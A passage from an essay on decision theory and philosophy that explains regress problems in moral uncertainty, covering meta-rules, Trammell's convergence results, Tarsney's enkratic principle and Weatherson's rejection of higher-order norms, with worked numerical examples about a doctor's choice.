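The philosopher Andrew Sepielli describes the problem in *Should You Look Before You Leap?* (2014), mainly for doubts about morality. He wants a morality that people can follow. Nobody can follow the instruction to produce the most utility, because nobody knows which act will do that. Maximising expected utility deals with doubts about the facts, but not with doubts about whether utilitarianism is correct. Sepielli and others have therefore proposed "meta-rules" for people with moral doubts, such as maximising expected moral value.

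The case for meta-rules rests on a comparison with ordinary risk. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines an asteroid with a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, and a $1 million device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though we would probably be wasting the money. Perhaps we should likewise avoid killing animals for food if there is even a modest chance that it is seriously wrong.

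Sepielli finds two difficulties in doubts about meta-rules, one of which is about consistency. Suppose an adviser, Tim, gives you a meta-rule, and you later tell him you doubt it. If he tells you to follow it anyway, it is unclear why he didn't just tell you to follow the correct morality. If he offers a further rule for your new doubt, it may conflict with his earlier advice, and you can ask which to follow.

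Sepielli takes up this difficulty in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, also from 2014, which allows for several "orders" of rationality. An act might be rational given your doubts about morality but irrational when you also consider your doubts about meta-rules. These judgements don't contradict each other, but you still have to decide what to do. Sepielli suspected that each higher order would permanently rule out some of the remaining options. The philosopher Christian Tarsney replies in *Metanormative Regress* (2019) that this wouldn't be enough. Someone who gives every possible rule at least a small chance of being right will never rule anything out, and that hardly means she may do whatever she likes.

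### Taking the leap later

The other difficulty is that if your doubts never run out, it seems no rule can guide you and everything you do is a leap of faith. Sepielli notes that life doesn't feel like this. When he plays a guitar, he knows what the strings are and just plays the chord, though he wouldn't bet his life on being right. With a banjo, he feels lost and has to work it out. He concludes that people need rules only for the doubts they consciously feel, and those doubts soon run out.

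This explains how people manage to act, but Sepielli doesn't think it justifies them. If a doctor who was unsure whether a medicine was safe for your child took a swig of coffee, felt a rush of confidence and wrote the prescription, you would be no happier than if she had written it while still in doubt.

Sepielli settles for a more modest claim, that meta-rules postpone recklessness without eliminating it. If you know of several plausible meta-rules and act on one as if the others didn't exist, you give no weight to views that you think may be correct. It is better to take them all into account, even if you accept a way of doing so without examining it, which is still a leap but at a higher level. He also recommends examining the meta-rules before combining them, because he sees no relevant difference between moral reasoning and gathering evidence, and I. J. Good showed in 1967 that more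 evidence is almost always worth having.

The two may not be so similar. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) considers the view that we should treat our own reasoning like any other instrument. On this view, if the doctor knows that her estimates are usually five too high after a night shift, she can subtract five. The paper argues that this approach can't coherently allow for genuine doubt about what rationality requires. The doctor can check her night-shift estimates against survival records, but she can't use those records to learn how much weight the worst case deserves.

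### Scores that close on one number

Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that under certain conditions a person can have doubts at every level and still reach a definite answer. Suppose she is unsure which of two rules is right, and an act scores 10 under one and 0 under the other. She considers two second-order rules for combining these scores. One weights them 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 8, and the other weights them 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 4. She doesn't know which second-order rule is right either, but the range of scores has shrunk from 10 points to 4.

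Now suppose that at every later level one rule weighs the preceding pair 0.75 to 0.25 and the other weighs them 0.25 to 0.75.

| Level | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.5 |

The gap halves each time, and both scores approach 6. If another act scores 5 under every rule, she can stop at the fourth level, where both scores for the first act are above 5, even though she never finds out which rule is right at any level.

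Trammell's result for finite levels needs several conditions:

1. Scores measure how much better one option is than another, and all the rules use the same scale.
2. At each level, she gives a positive probability to only finitely many rules, and each of them can score every option.
3. If an act's scores at some level differ, its overall score lies strictly between the highest and the lowest. Trammell calls this the Dominance Principle.
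4. Slightly changing the scores that go into a rule only slightly changes the score that comes out.
5. The same rule is correct at every level, so she has the same doubts at each.

The example doesn't quite meet the last condition, because the weights change after the second level, but it still works because they stay the same from then on. If they kept changing, the scores might never meet. Starting from 8 and 4, later rules could give 7.5 and 4.5, then 7.25 and 4.75, with each step half as large as the one before. The scores would then approach 7 and 5, and the gap between them would never fall below 2.

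She could take the midpoint, 6, but that is a further rule, which she may doubt too. Trammell therefore continues the series through the transfinite ordinals, as Lipman did for the costs of thinking, and proves that the scores must then become equal even without the fourth and fifth conditions. Roughly, the lowest score has to rise at every new level as long as a gap remains, and there are more ordinals than possible rises.

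### The doctor's two rules

Trammell has an example much like the choice between A and C. Suppose the doctor thinks two rules are equally likely to be correct. The average rule scores an option at its expected value, and the cautious rule scores it halfway between its expected value and its worst possible value. C has an expected value of 92 and a worst possible value of 84, so it scores 92 under the average rule and 88 under the cautious one. A is certain to save 90, so it scores 90 under both.

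She then applies the same two rules to her doubt about C's score. The average of 92 and 88 is 90. The cautious score is 89, halfway between that average and the lower score of 88. She repeats this at each level.

| Level | C under the average rule | C under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 88 |
| 2 | 90 | 89 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 89.25 |
| 4 | 89.375 | 89.3125 |

C's scores converge to 89⅓. From the third level on, both scores are below 90, so she should keep A. But by the same method, she should choose C if she is more than two-thirds confident in the average rule.

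Going up a few levels won't always settle a choice. If A were certain to save exactly 89⅓ patients per hundred, A and C would be equally good. But at every finite level, C would rank above A under the average rule and below it under the cautious one. She could discover the tie only by reasoning about the whole series, as Trammell does. That takes only a short proof, but it differs from going up one level at a time and waiting for the doubts to disappear.

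### When the rules share no scale

The doctor measures everything in lives, but rival moral theories may have no common unit. As Sepielli points out, nothing in utilitarianism lets us work out whether the moral difference between two acts is larger or smaller on that theory than on a rival one.

Suppose a woman gives equal weight to two theories. Under one, keeping a promise is worth 10 and breaking it 0. Under the other, keeping it is worth 0 and breaking it 6. On average, keeping the promise is worth 5 and breaking it 3. If we double the numbers in the second theory, which may be only a change of units, breaking it is worth 6 on average and keeping it is still worth 5. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 treating the best options under each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. Sepielli objects that this imposes a comparison from outside and doesn't tell us how the theories' values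 compare.

Without a fixed scale, the series may never settle. In a 2014 example from William MacAskill, someone choosing between two acts is unsure about both the facts and how to respond to risk.

| Probability | Value of the first act | Value of the second act |
|---|---|---|
| 18/23 | 0 | 1 |
| 5/23 | 4 | 0 |

She gives probability 18/23 to going by expected value and 5/23 to a rule that averages the square roots of the values. The first act scores 20/23 by expected value and 10/23 by square roots. The second scores 18/23 by both. If only the differences matter, we may subtract the lower score from each pair. Multiplying everything by 23/2 then gives this:

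| Probability | Score of the first act | Score of the second act |
|---|---|---|
| 18/23 | 1 | 0 |
| 5/23 | 0 | 4 |

The two acts have swapped places. If she rescales the scores at every level, they will go on swapping forever.

Trammell answers that the decision-maker isn't free to rescale the levels separately, since a score at any level is what the act's overall score would be if she knew the correct rule for that level. He also rejects the square-root rule because its results depend on the arbitrary choice of units. Both replies are reasonable within his framework, but Tarsney points out that many moral theories don't supply such scores, and neither do some popular meta-rules, such as choosing the option most likely to be right. Trammell also assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on what she does, so his theorem doesn't cover doubts about whether to follow causal or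 evidential decision theory.

### When a rule won't average

The Dominance Principle excludes rules that go only by the lowest score or only by the highest. Trammell calls these rules "stubborn". If a decision-maker thinks that, at every level, either rule might be correct, an act that starts with scores of 10 and 0 will keep those scores however many levels she considers.

A different problem can arise when one rule keeps a small share of her confidence at every level. Suppose one act has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth nothing, while a second is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every level, she is 99 per cent confident in expected value and 1 per cent confident in the worst-case rule. By expected value, the first act scores 0.99, then 0.99², then 0.99³, because each level gives a 1 per cent weight to the worst-case score of 0. By the 917th level,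 its score is below the second act's, which is still 0.0001. She should therefore choose the second act, because of a rule she thinks is almost certainly wrong.

Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, and doesn't think he can completely rule out stubborn rules. He notes that compromise can spread too, so the scores will still meet if levels without any stubborn rules keep appearing, however rarely. That helps only if she is certain at those levels that no stubborn rule is correct, and it is hard to see why she would be.

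### Stopping at the second level

Tarsney thinks the regress shows that some rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is rationally permissible only if some true norm permits it and applies to the person.
2. Suppose norms apply only to people who accept them. Someone who doubts a norm then needs a higher one that permits her to act despite her doubt.
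3. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt, at every level, about whether any given option is permissible.
4. So if norms apply only to people who accept them, a reasonable person may never do anything.
5. But reasonable people can sometimes act rationally, so at least one norm applies regardless of what they believe about it.

Tarsney focuses on people with unlimited powers of calculation, so critics can't object that thinking takes time and effort. They could reject the third step by holding that reasonable people are certain of the truth about rationality, but few philosophers seem to be certain of it.

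Tarsney proposes only one norm that applies whatever a person believes, the enkratic principle. In its simplest form, it requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. Following Ralph Wedgwood, he extends it to people who are uncertain, who should choose an option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the actual reasons for it. To calculate the expectation, a person weights what each moral theory implies about those reasons by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true, and no further step is needed. If two options tie for the highest, she may choose either.

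An obvious objection is that someone might have good grounds for thinking this principle false, and it seems odd to call her irrational for following her own view of rationality. Tarsney replies that rationality is about matching one's choices to one's beliefs about what matters. In his view, being rational, unlike a patient's life, matters only because it tends to lead people to do what they have most reason to do. In the version he published in 2024, he adds that if being certain an act was rational were enough to make it so, nobody who was certain could be mistaken, and alphabetical decision theory would be rational for anyone sure enough of it.

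If the woman with the promise doesn't know whether the second theory's units are as given or twice as large, Tarsney would have her average over the possibilities. If she gives each an equal chance, breaking the promise is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 and keeping it is worth 5, so she should keep it. This solution also works only if all the possible conversions belong on one scale. Tarsney thinks something like this is probably right, but admits he isn't sure.

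### Denying that the regress starts

In a 2014 article and a 2019 book, Brian Weatherson rejects all higher-order norms. On his view, what people ought to do can depend on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their doubts about which norms are correct. If eating meat is permissible, someone with excellent arguments that it is wrong still has no obligation to avoid it. The doctor who doubts the average rule ought to follow it if it is correct, so she needs no further rule for handling her doubt, and no regress begins.

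Elizabeth Harman supports this view with the example of a father who comes to suspect that driving is incompatible with women's proper role and refuses to teach his daughter to drive. She argues that his suspicion alone doesn't make his refusal right in any interesting sense. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), Sepielli answers that the probability of the moral claim matters, not the father's confidence in it, and puts that probability at about zero.

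He also objects that a norm that ignores moral doubt "would leave the agent uncertain what to do". A person who can't tell which act is right can still try her best to do what she has reason to do, and she needs a norm that identifies that best attempt. He suspects that Weatherson's allies do the same when they are in serious doubt.

In a passage Tarsney quotes, Weatherson replies that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Any theory, including Sepielli's theory about how to handle doubt, sets a standard that somebody could sincerely reject. This seems right, and Tarsney accepts it. His own principle can't guide someone who doubts it. So the complaint about guidance can't by itself refute Weatherson, though Tarsney's principle does guide people through doubts on which Weatherson offers no advice.

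Abelard Podgorski has made a different objection, which Tarsney finds almost conclusive. The problem arises in cases like this one. Suppose that donors ought to save as many lives as possible, but a woman is 90 per cent confident that they ought to help the poorest people instead. A friend who knows the correct theory has put a cheque for the charity it favours in a white envelope and a cheque for the other charity in a brown one. She can post only one. She is certain that she should post the white envelope, because it is better whichever theory is correct. But by her own beliefs there is a 90 per cent chance that the cheque for saving lives is in the brown envelope. If what she ought to do depends on her beliefs about the envelopes but not on her doubts about morality, she ought to post the brown one, even though she is certain, and correct, that it is worse.

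Weatherson could say that she should be certain of the correct theory, and therefore of what is in the white envelope. That would avoid the result, but his view would no longer be about what people in doubt should do.

### Choosing between A and C today

On Weatherson's view, the doctor should adopt C if the correct rule is to go by the average, and keep A if the correct rule is to be cautious. She can go on studying the arguments, but her doubts about which rule is correct don't make a compromise right.

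If choiceworthiness here is just the number of lives saved, she should adopt C under Tarsney's principle of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Her doubt about caution is a doubt about rationality, so she may set it aside. But Tarsney uses this principle mainly as a familiar example and prefers a weaker one, which rules out an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some. C is more likely to save 100 patients and A is more likely to save at least 90, so on these figures alone she may choose either. Tarsney thinks the two principles usually agree closely in practice, where people face many other uncertainties.

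Under Trammell's method, she keeps A if she thinks the two rules equally likely, provided she is certain that no stubborn rule is correct. Sepielli would have her consider the competing meta-rules, take into account all those she finds plausible, and then act without having settled every doubt. This is the easiest advice to follow, but it doesn't determine her choice. At the second level, C and A tie at 90 under the average rule. If she stops there and acts on the average rule, she may choose either, but if she goes one level higher, she will keep A.
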